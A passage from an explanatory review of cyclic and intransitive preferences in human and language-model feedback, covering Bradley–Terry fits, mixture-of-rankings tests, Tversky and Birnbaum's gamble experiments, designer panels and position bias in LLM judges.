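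P(A beats B) = h_AB, P(B beats C) = h_BC, P(C beats A) = 1 − h_AC.

If h is the same for all three pairs, the larger group's preference wins every comparison and there is no cycle. But a developer might send the first two pairs to the helpfulness team and the third, which compares full compliance with a refusal, to the safety team. Every link in the cycle then holds 100 percent of the time, and the rates add up to 300 percent, even though there are only two rankings and each is consistent.

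Shares of 90, 90 and 70 percent would exactly reproduce the choices of Bob's adviser. The adviser, too, could be perfectly consistent if Bob offered A against C on a different mix of days than the other two pairs.

Pair-dependent context can produce any table of rates, so it can't be tested without some record of who judged what. But we can still use the rates to calculate how much the mix of contexts must have differed between pairs. Suppose we could give all three pairs the same mix by replacing at most a share δ of the judgments on each. This would change each rate by at most δ, so the original rates add up to at most 2 + 3δ. For Bob's adviser, whose rates total 2.1, δ must be at least 3.3 percent. For a cycle with 100 percent on every link, δ must be at least one-third. Condorcet's three equal groups produce such a cycle with δ at exactly one-third, if the group that disagrees with each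 link never judges that pair.

A developer who knows which annotators judged which pairs can check whether the mix of annotators differed by this much between pairs. Assigning annotators and instructions to pairs at random avoids the problem, apart from chance differences between the pairs.

### When the pair determines the criterion

Random assignment doesn't help if annotators choose a criterion after seeing the two responses. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, model a person who would rank a full set of items by a weighted sum of all their features. When she sees only two items, she considers just the features on which they differ most. In the following case, she uses one feature per comparison and gives all features equal weight:

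| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A and B differ most in accuracy, so she prefers A. B and C differ most in clarity, so she prefers B. C and A differ most in completeness, so she prefers C. If she follows Bradley–Terry on the feature she uses, she makes these choices 95, 95 and 98 percent of the time, far above the limit for a mixture of rankings. But if she considered all the features, she would rank the responses C, B, A.

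It is debatable whether her criterion counts as hidden. The reward model receives both responses, so a pairwise model could learn her rule, and knowing who judged would add nothing. But a pairwise model that predicted her choices perfectly would reproduce the cycle, when a developer probably wants the ranking she would give if she considered every feature. Bower and Balzano show how to recover that ranking when the developer knows which features people use for each pair. Logistic regression on those features alone estimates the feature weights, as long as the comparisons vary enough to determine all of them. In the example, each comparison measures one weight, so three comparisons are enough.

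Their real-world example is less extreme. In an earlier study, people judged which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B 100 percent of the time, B beat C 67 percent of the time, and A beat C 70 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C 100 percent of the time. Bower and Balzano suggest that people compared A with B and A with C by how irregular their outlines were, but had to weigh many features to compare B with C. These preferences do not form a cycle. The rates around the loop (100 for A over B, 67 for B over C and 30 for C over A) add up to 197 percent, which is just within the limit, so people with different but fixed ideas of compactness could have produced the same figures.

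### When attention is unknown

Developers usually don't know what annotators noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this case using log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), which in the Bradley–Terry model equals the difference between the two scores. Xing writes the log-odds that response i beats response j as

ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij(R_i − R_j).

Here R is the reward that a careful judge would give. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. The default η is a bias towards one response for reasons other than reward, such as its format or position.

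Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can match a table of rates exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. For three responses, the condition is ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0. Log-odds computed from scores always satisfy it, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

This test is stricter than checking for a cycle or for a mixture of rankings. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults, but annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 88 percent of the time. There is no cycle, and the rates around the loop add up to 188 percent, so a mixture of rankings could produce them. But the log-odds add up to 2 instead of zero, so no scores fit exactly. The best-fitting scores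 place B above A, even though A is better and wins most of their direct comparisons, because B's large margin over C raises its score.

Without defaults, uneven attention can't produce a cycle, because the majority always favors the response with the higher reward, unless attention is zero and the comparison is even. A default that gives each response a fixed bonus can produce a cycle if attention is uneven. If attention is the same for every pair, it can't, because the bonus becomes part of the response's score. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and format bonuses of 0, 1.5 and 3. If attention β is 2 for A against B and for B against C, but 0 for A against C, the preferences form a cycle, with log-odds of 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 3 for C over A.

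Xing also applied the test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2 percent of their weighted sum of squares. In simulations where scores fitted exactly, the average was 2.5 percent (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single score per model, but the misfit is small and no individual loop of three models stood out. Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06.

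The Arena votes combine many users and prompts, and Xing acknowledges that this alone could make the log-odds fail the test. The result therefore doesn't show that users' preferences are cyclic, or that limited attention caused the misfit.

More votes of the same kind would not settle the cause. Xing shows that any rewards and attention multipliers can match the observed rates perfectly if each default is set to η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij(R_i − R_j). For Jim's adviser, the log-odds are 0.69 on each link. If every β is 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit her choices with defaults of −0.31, −0.31 and 2.69. The opposite rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit equally well with defaults of 1.69, 1.69 and −1.31. If we rule out defaults, the majority choices reveal the order of the rewards but not the distances between them, because a large difference that is hard to notice can give the same rate as a small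 one that is easy to notice.

Other measurements, such as response time, could help to separate the two. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. Some participants were six times as sensitive to this difference as others. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), and the response time gave more, but still very little (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Comparing long written answers may work differently, since reading time would also affect how long people take.

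Developers could also record attributes of each comparison and estimate how much of a cycle those attributes explain. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) divides the log-odds that one item beats another into a part explained by the recorded attributes, a part explained by one score per item, and a remainder that no scores can reproduce. In preference data, a suitable attribute might be the difference between two responses on whichever criterion the annotators applied. Okahara and colleagues tested the model on simulations and two datasets on animal dominance, but not on human feedback. A large remainder would not prove that annotators have cyclic preferences, because an unrecorded attribute may have caused the cycle.

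## Do people's choices show cycles that differences in taste cannot explain?

Psychologists have looked for cycles within individuals since at least May's marriage-partner experiment of 1954. They need each person to judge the same pairs many times to distinguish a cycle from a mistake or a change of mood. Most use gambles, because a gamble has few attributes and the experimenter can adjust each one.

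The best-known of these experiments appeared in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Guo's *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (2018) describes its five gambles. The first paid $5 with probability 7/24, and each later one paid 25 cents less but won slightly more often, so the fifth paid $4 with probability 11/24. Participants saw each probability as the shaded part of a wheel, without numbers. Neighbouring wheels look almost the same, so Tversky expected people to ignore the difference and take the higher prize. The first and last wheels differ visibly, so he expected people to take the better chance of winning. Someone who chooses this way prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but prefers the fifth to the first. The same rule produces all these choices, so recording who judged, or when, would not remove the cycle.

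Tversky started with 18 volunteers and used a preliminary test to pick the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each judged all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with decoys in between. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person picked it over the other more than half the time, and concluded that some people's preferences cycle consistently and predictably.

Tversky's criterion was weak stochastic transitivity, which Jim's adviser violates even though she follows a ranking every day. His significance test was also wrong. Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985, and only one of the violations he had reported remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky in the two decades before their 2011 paper, but fewer than 25 citations of the correction.

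### The 2011 reanalysis

Regenwetter and colleagues asked instead whether some mixture of rankings could have produced the choice rates in Tversky's data and in data from more than 20 other studies. With five options, this means checking 20 triangle inequalities. If a person's rates break any of them, the test calculates how often chance alone would push the rates that far past the limit. It covers all 20 inequalities together because 20 separate tests would produce too many false positives.

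They also ran their own version of the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students judged three sets of five gambles: Tversky's with updated prizes, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student judged every pair 20 times.

| Data | Tables of choice rates | Past the limit | Significantly past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's participants | 8 | 6 | 1 |
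| Pooled data from other studies | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| New experiment, updated prizes | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| New experiment, equal average payoffs | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| New experiment, goods as prizes | 18 | 6 | 0 |

The two significant results in the new experiment came from the same student. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences, since a test at the 5 percent level should produce about this many false alarms. This slightly overstates the expected number, because the 5 percent rate applies to people whose true rates lie exactly on the limit, and people well inside it should produce fewer false alarms. They also found one clear exception in an experiment on birds, where 4 of the 12 went significantly past the limit.

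The test is reasonably sensitive. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 randomly chosen tables outside the limit, with 20 judgments per pair, the test detected 77 percent of them. But it can't detect a cycle that stays within the limit, so the reanalysis shows that people rarely have cycles too strong for a mixture of rankings to explain, but doesn't show whether they have weaker ones. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit the same data.

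*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports a similar pattern in repeated choices among works of art, brands and gambles. Most participants made choices consistent with a probabilistic model of transitivity, including everyone with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a brain region involved in valuing options.

### Are one person's answers independent?

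The 2011 test assumes that a person draws a new ranking for every question, so one answer doesn't help predict the next once the overall rates are known. Birnbaum thought this implausible and checked it by comparing each student's 20 rounds of answers in the new experiment. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds further apart agreed less (the median correlation between agreement and distance was −0.58), which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment.

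Drift alone doesn't break the triangle inequality, as long as the person answers every pair in the same mix of moods. But because of drift, 20 answers contain less information than the test assumes, and their order is evidence that the rates leave out.

Birnbaum prefers what he calls a true-and-error model. Within a short session, a person has one fixed set of true preferences, which may or may not be cyclic. Each answer then has some chance e of being a mistake, because the person misreads a number, say, or presses the wrong button. The value of e can differ from one question to another. To estimate it, the experimenter asks each question twice in the same session and counts how often the two answers differ:

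P(the two answers differ) = 2e(1 − e).

If people reverse themselves 18 percent of the time, e is 10 percent. The formula doesn't depend on what they truly prefer, so it gives the error rate without assuming that anyone is consistent.

Repeating the same questions within a session makes it possible to separate cycles from mistakes. Someone who prefers A to B to C but errs on 10 percent of answers will choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 8 percent of the time, by getting only the last question wrong. If asked all three questions twice in one session, they will produce this cycle both times less than 1 percent of the time. A person who keeps repeating the cycle within a session is therefore probably reporting their actual preferences.

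Under Birnbaum's model, a person with a single ranking can also violate the triangle inequality through ordinary mistakes. Suppose a person always ranks the options A, B, C but errs 10 percent of the time on A against B, 10 percent on B against C, and 30 percent on A against C. They then choose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and C over A 30 percent. These are the same rates as for Bob's adviser, and no mixture of rankings can produce them. In the terms used earlier, the mistakes are pair-dependent context. Birnbaum's model allows this pattern, though it is odd for mistakes to be most common on the pair that is furthest apart.

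Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo replied, in a paper that Guo reprints, that a test with three options is too easy to pass because six of the eight possible patterns of answers contain no cycle. With five options, only 120 of 1,024 patterns contain no cycle. But collecting an average of 25 observations per pattern would then take 256,000 choices, compared with 250 choices for 25 observations per pair.

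They also point out that Birnbaum has to make an assumption about when a person's preferences change. Suppose someone alternates between a cycle and its reverse, but switches one question before the experimenter's block of questions ends. In that block, the person chooses A over B and B over C under the first cycle, then A over C under the reverse. The block looks consistent, although the person never held a consistent ranking.

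They partly agreed with the larger worry that cyclic preferences can pass the 2011 test. They fitted a mixture of rules like Tversky's, some of which produce cycles, and found that it could account for some of the same data. In a 2012 experiment reported in Guo's thesis, a mixture of rankings fitted 64 of 67 people in the first session and all 54 who returned for a second. A mixture of Tversky-style rules fitted 51 people in the first session and 40 in the second. Many people's choice rates are therefore compatible with both explanations.

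Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) continued the argument about independence in *Reply*, objecting that Birnbaum's newer tests had unknown false-alarm rates and that the tests' results did not replicate within the same participant. Birnbaum answered that in his critics' own simulations, one test's false-alarm rate was 4.7 percent, slightly below the intended 5 percent.

### Some people do have cycles

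Despite this disagreement about method, Birnbaum accepted in 2011 that there was very little evidence for Tversky's kind of cycle. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) had tested gambles similar to Tversky's with much larger prizes, and estimated that about 1 percent of people had truly cyclic preferences on one set of three gambles. *Risky decision making* lists three failed attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern.

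The most suggestive case in the 2011 data was a student who preferred the first gamble to the second 90 percent of the time, the second to the third 85 percent, the third to the fourth 80 percent, and the fourth to the first 80 percent. This is the kind of cycle Tversky predicted, with the fifth gamble left out. The rates add up to 335 percent, but a mixture of rankings allows at most 300 percent for a cycle of four. The student made all four of these choices in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum still wasn't sure the cycle was real, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five and he had looked at the most striking one.

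Stronger evidence came from a different design. In 2018 Butler and Pogrebna published gambles meant to trap people who choose whichever option is more likely to pay more. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used four of their sets of three. In one of them, the prize depends on the colour of a marble, with all colours equally likely:

| Marble | X pays | Y pays | Z pays |
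|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $15 | $10 | $27 |
| White | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Blue | $3 | $10 | $5 |

X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two, so a person who chooses by counting colours has cyclic preferences. The colours correspond to the three voters in Condorcet's paradox. The cycles among May's students have the same explanation if the students chose by counting criteria.

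Each participant answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum excluded two people who answered almost at random. Among the other 22 people, 20 had a consistent ranking as their most common pattern, usually the one that favours the safest gamble. But seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and cycles made up about 14 percent of the estimated true patterns overall. Three people had the cycle that comes from counting colours, and four had its reverse, which regret theory predicts for people who give extra weight to large differences in prizes.

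One participant followed the colour-counting cycle an estimated 95 percent of the time. Another began with mostly consistent answers, then gave that cycle both times on every set in each of the last eight sessions, 64 times in a row. A person who drew a fresh ranking for each question could show a given cycle at most 30 percent of the time, and so could not plausibly produce that run. Yet the second participant's rates over the whole experiment added up to between 152 and 178 percent on the four sets, well within the limits of the triangle inequality, so the 2011 test would have missed the cycle.

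The figure of seven in 22 may not generalise. Birnbaum picked the four sets that had produced the most cycles in the earlier study, and he grants that hours of near-identical questions might have led people to invent a rule they would not otherwise use. His model also failed to fit three of the 22 people, including the one who switched to the cycle, although that person's raw answers are hard to interpret any other way.

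*Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to Birnbaum's earlier reanalysis of the 2018 data, accepts his model as a coherent way to test for cycles but notes that others dispute it. The two camps now disagree more about the statistics than about the facts. Both find that most people are consistent most of the time. The later experiments also find that some people have real cycles when the options are likely to produce them.

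The most relevant of these results for text may be a 2015 experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues, which Birnbaum reviews. They described options with unfamiliar attributes or left out some information, so that people had to judge each option against whatever was shown with it. Five of 22 participants showed the predicted cycle significantly often, and an analysis using the true-and-error model confirmed this result. An annotator comparing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject is arguably in a similar position, though the experiment is too small to estimate how often cycles occur in language-model feedback.

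### Designers judging AI images

Human feedback usually comes from groups, and the judgments collected in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) can be used to count cycles in a group's majority preferences. Professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs that four image generators had made from the same prompts. One panel of five designers judged aesthetic criteria such as colour harmony, and another panel of five judged how well each image followed its description. The two panels covered nine criteria, each with its own 80 prompts, and every designer on a panel compared all six pairs of images for each prompt.

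The released data contain 3,600 sets of six comparisons, and no individual designer has a cycle in any of them. This isn't evidence about the designers, because misclicks alone should have produced some cycles. Someone with a perfectly clear ranking of four images who misclicked once in 100 comparisons would produce a cycle in about 3 percent of sets, or roughly 100 sets here. The designers kept choosing until their ranking settled, and Zhu and colleagues then converted the choices into rankings with a Bradley–Terry fit. This procedure probably removed any cycles.

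Majority cycles did occur. Zhu and colleagues counted a prompt if the panel's majorities on its four images contained at least one cycle of three, and compared the results with three older datasets cut down to the same size, five people and four items:

| Data | Prompts or samples with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Designers, by criterion | 6% to 15% |
| Sushi rankings | 11% |
| Film ratings | 15% |
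| Photo-style AI images | 6% |
| Five people ranking at random | 21% |

Across all nine criteria, the designers' majorities formed cycles on 84 of 720 prompts, or 12 percent. Since each designer's recorded ranking is consistent, every one of these cycles comes from pooling. The same is true of the sushi data, where about 5,000 people each ranked different kinds of sushi, and of the film data, where each person rated films from 1 to 5. Cycles in roughly one small panel out of ten are therefore unremarkable even if nobody has cyclic preferences. (The film figure may be a little high, because people often give two films the same rating and something has to break the tie.)

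### Do few cycles mean shared taste?

Zhu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the designers have no factions, and that a model with a separate component for each group of annotators would therefore have no groups to fit. They reason that a panel split into factions would produce more cycles than random raters, while a panel with a weak common ranking plus noise would produce fewer. All nine criteria showed fewer cycles than random raters would produce, four of them significantly fewer.

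The first step of this argument holds only for some factions. A panel of five drawn at random from Condorcet's three equal groups has a majority cycle whenever no group supplies three or more members, which happens 37 percent of the time. A low rate of cycles is therefore good evidence against a split like that. But two groups with fixed rankings never produce a cycle, whatever their sizes.

Zhu and colleagues also use two other measures, but neither rules out a panel split into factions. One is the average size of the majority, which ranged from 72 to 77 percent across the nine criteria. The other is the average correlation between two designers' rankings (Kendall's tau, the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently), which ranged from 0.10 to 0.22. For example, three of five designers might rank the images A, B, C, D while the other two rank them C, D,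 A, B. All five would agree that A beats B and C beats D, and they would split three to two on the other four pairs. The average majority would be 73 percent and the average correlation 0.20, both within the observed ranges. There would be no cycles, even though the panel consists entirely of two factions.

Four-to-one splits made up 36 percent of all comparisons in the real panels, but the example has none. Noise in the designers' choices would create some such splits, along with a few cycles. So the figures are compatible with a weak common ranking, as Zhu and colleagues say, but also with two groups that have different tastes and choose noisily, or with a majority and a dissenter.

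The data show some sign of the last of these. In the aesthetics panel, the same designer belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria. In the other panel, one designer did so on three of four. Zhu and colleagues treat these designers as outliers whose answers might deserve less weight, but they could equally have a minority taste that more people in a larger panel would share. Counting cycles discards the record of who gave each judgment, but the dataset includes it, so one could check directly whether the same designers side together from one prompt to the next.

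### Elections and larger groups

Social choice theorists have counted majority cycles in real votes for decades. In a 2014 survey of 37 studies, Adrian Van Deemen found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9 percent. The true rate may be lower, since researchers are more likely to write up an election that contains a cycle.

Cycles are much more common in small groups than in large ones. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17 percent of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2 percent of those with at least 100. Small and large groups may vote about different things, which could explain part of the difference, but chance alone would also produce more cycles in small groups. A population that splits evenly on every pair has no cycle, but panels of five drawn from it show one on 21 percent of prompts. The designers' 12 percent is therefore weak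 evidence of how often designers in general would form a cycle.

The figure for posters is even weaker evidence about text. Chatbot answers differ in ways that posters do not, such as whether they are true, and the annotators are seldom professionals in the subject. A comparable figure for text would require each member of a panel to judge every pair among three or more responses, so it cannot be calculated from datasets with two responses per prompt, such as HelpSteer3-Preference.

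## Do language models used as annotators mix several orderings?

Language models now supply many of the preference labels that developers once collected from people. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model compares responses according to written principles. A 2023 comparison found that such labels aligned models about as well as human labels did. Human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), but developers often add synthetic data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) analyzes datasets that combine human and model labels.

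Any cycles in a labelling model's judgments therefore enter the training data. How often they occur depends on the model and the task. When models judged long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a transitivity index that ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models.

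*ELSPR* (2025) proposes cleaning non-transitive preferences out of the data used to train evaluator models. This makes sense if the cycles are errors, but if a model answers from several consistent orderings, cleaning would discard evidence of them. Even without disagreement between annotators, a single model's answers can vary with random sampling, the wording of the question, the order of the responses and the labels attached to them. Any of these can act as hidden context.

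### One ordering plus noise

Chawla, Thompson and Young looked for several orderings within single models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks called for judgments about which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a task taken from the Moral Machine experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The other two had correct answers: which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

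They first tested whether one ordering plus independent noise could explain the answers. If so, strong stochastic transitivity should hold. They ranked each set of three items by Borda count and measured how far the first item's win rate against the third fell below the larger of the other two win rates. They then fitted win rates that depended only on the gap in Borda count, simulated 1,000 datasets from them, and compared the average shortfall in the simulated data with that in the real data.

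The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained with the wording and order held fixed. Its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The smallest of these would make no practical difference.

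Showing that a model's choices don't fit a single ordering with independent noise doesn't establish that the model has several distinct orderings. Suppose A is a copy of B with a typo corrected, and C is a very different answer. A model might pick A over B 95 percent of the time, B over C 55 percent and A over C 56 percent, because its evaluations of A and B vary together. Strong transitivity would require it to pick A over C at least 95 percent of the time. By the theorem credited to Block and Marschak, such correlated noise is still a mixture of rankings in the broad sense, but it needn't involve a few separate sets of values. Noise that is larger for some pairs than for others can also violate strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from distinct orderings.

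The labels are also a problem because the published procedure assigns each pair of items two random letters once and keeps them for every repetition. A model that favours one letter would be biased the same way every time it saw that pair, and fixing the wording and order wouldn't remove this bias. Chawla and colleagues did not check for it separately.

### Fitting a mixture to one model

Their second step was to fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture draws a component k with probability π_k. Within that component, item i beats item j with probability

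P_k(i beats j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)σ(θ_ik − θ_jk).

Here θ_ik is the item's score in component k, and α_k is the share of choices made by a coin flip. The coin flip is there because models sometimes refuse to choose or say that they are picking at random. If α is 0.2 and the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring item wins 80 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. The predicted rate for a pair is the average over components:

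P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k P_k(i beats j).

The fit allowed up to five components. The table gives the effective number of components, which accounts for their weights. Two equally weighted components count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as 1.4. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
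| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

The fit clearly had more than one component in 19 of the 28 cases. The other nine are hard to reconcile with the first test. For example, OLMo 3 had the fifth-largest excess on half-lives, 7.7 points, but its fit had only one component. A single component always satisfies strong transitivity, even with coin flips, so something other than a few distinct orderings probably caused the violations there.

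To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues hid all comparisons of a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden win rates. They repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. The mixture usually predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without coin flips. Quirks of individual pairs, including their letters, can't explain the improvement, because the model wasn't fitted to the hidden pairs.

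The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Five of the seven models still had more than one component on jokes, which is a reason to doubt some of the components. The comparison also didn't include a competitor that allows truly cyclic preferences, such as a pairwise preference model, so it supports several orderings over one but doesn't show that several orderings predict better than a model with real cycles would.

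### Values or confusion?

When a model's answers on a factual task split into several components, those components can't represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41 percent, but 41st out of 50 in its main component. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call these persistent errors about particular items structured confusion. Structured confusion still fits the definition of hidden context, but a developer would want to correct the errors rather than preserve them as a minority view.

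On moral questions, they interpret the components as different systems of value. However, the same confusion could occur there, and no answer key would reveal it. The components have no independent validation. Chawla and colleagues suggest examining the text that reasoning models write before answering, which could show whether a model appeals to different principles when different components seem to be active. The fit also combines all four prompt wordings, so some components may reflect the prompt rather than anything that varies within the model.

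They fitted the same mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine and found three components:

- The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals.
- The second, with 26 percent, reverses this preference. It protects law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.
- The third, with 15 percent, has no clear relation to the ranking that Gemma 4 31B produced.

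These weights are shares of comparisons, not of people. The fit used only the total wins for each pair, so the second component could come from a quarter of the voters always using that ordering or from most voters using it some of the time. The held-out test covered only the language models, so the human components have less support.

Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human component (a rank correlation of 0.68). If a developer replaced human voters with this model, the labels would mostly follow the majority's ordering, and the minority's ordering would disappear from the data. The labels would also depend heavily on which model the developer chose, because the overall rankings of Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 12B are almost unrelated (0.06).

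### How often does the mixture itself fail?

A mixture of rankings can fit a model's choices better than one ordering does and still fail to reproduce them. Song and colleagues directly tested whether a mixture could reproduce the choices of 20 open-weight models. They used five sets of gambles like Tversky's, each written in six ways, which gave 30 tables of choice rates per model. They calculated each rate from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers and averaged over both presentation orders. Because they used these probabilities instead of sampled answers, the tables have no sampling error.

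At the default temperature, about 26 percent of tables contained a cycle, but only about 11 percent broke the triangle inequality. A mixture of rankings could therefore reproduce more than half of the tables with cycles, even if every table that broke the inequality also had a cycle.

Results differed greatly between models. Gemma 3 27B passed the mixture test on only five or six of its 30 tables. Instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use as annotators, had fewer cycles than base models but failed the mixture test more often, on 17 percent of tables compared with 5 percent. Base models may pass more often only because their rates are closer to 50 percent.

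The direction of the cycles also suggests a systematic cause. Song and colleagues found that 330 of 6,000 sets of three gambles were cyclic, and 222 of those followed the pattern that Tversky predicted for people. A mixture of orderings could produce this pattern, but so could one fixed rule like Tversky's.

The earlier *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama models and found substantial evidence against a mixture of orderings in only 10 of 300 cases. It used sampled answers, so small violations could go undetected. The later study counted violations of any size.

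The mixture did much worse on moral choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five widely used models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two wrongs was worse. Each set contained seven wrongs, one for each of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. There were six sets, ordered by severity, and each model judged every pair in both presentation orders. That produced 60 tables, which Wasson and colleagues tested separately:

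| | Tables that passed |
|---|---|
| No cycle | 36 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings fits | 13 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |

Of the 24 tables with a cycle, at least 11 can't have come from any mixture of rankings that stays the same across pairs. This is the strongest evidence here against the hidden-context explanation, though some of these tables may exceed the limit for such a mixture only slightly. For example, if a model picks A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, and A over C 97 percent, its rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 201 percent, and the limit is 200. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and labelling models may behave differently when they can reason.

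When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 tables, four of the five models passed both the cycle test and the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on the average even though it had failed on every individual table. Averaging tables that are all mixtures always gives a mixture, but averaging tables that fail the test can also give one. Song and colleagues averaged over presentation orders, so for the same reason their 11 percent may understate how often the mixture fails within a single order. Pooled labels can also look like a mixture of consistent orderings when the labels from each context are inconsistent.

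### How much does position bias contribute?

Presentation order is a form of hidden context that developers can control. In 26 of 30 cases in Wasson and colleagues' study, reversing the order changed either the ranking or the violations that prevented one.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured non-transitivity in language models' judgments of chatbot responses. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4 to 8 percent of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23 percent, depending on which three chatbots they compared. Both judges are now several generations old. These figures include many cases that aren't cycles, because Xu and colleagues treated any preference rate between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie and counted a case as non-transitive if, for example, A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. Without the tie rule, the figures fell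 to between 0.2 and 2.9 percent for both judges.

Nearly all the non-transitive cases involved position bias. In the comparison of three similar chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo favoured the same response in both orders, on all three pairs, for 217 of roughly 800 instructions. Only one of those 217 was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the rest. This doesn't prove that position caused those 67, because when responses are close in quality, a judge is more likely to change its answer and ties and reversals are also most common.

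A simple model shows what position bias can do. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by d, and whichever response comes first gets a bonus b. Averaged over both orders, A's win rate is

½σ(d + b) + ½σ(d − b).

This is the earlier formula for two groups of equal size, so the rate is above one half exactly when d is positive. Position bias of this kind can't create a cycle if the judge sees both orders, even if b varies between pairs. But it can push a rate close to one half, and so produce many of the ties in Xu and colleagues' count.

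A cycle is easy to produce when each pair is shown in only one order. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the bonus for coming first is 1.5. If B comes before A, C before B, and A before C, then B beats A 62 percent of the time, C beats B 62 percent and A beats C 97 percent. The total of 221 percent exceeds the limit for any mixture of rankings because a different item gets the bonus in each pair.

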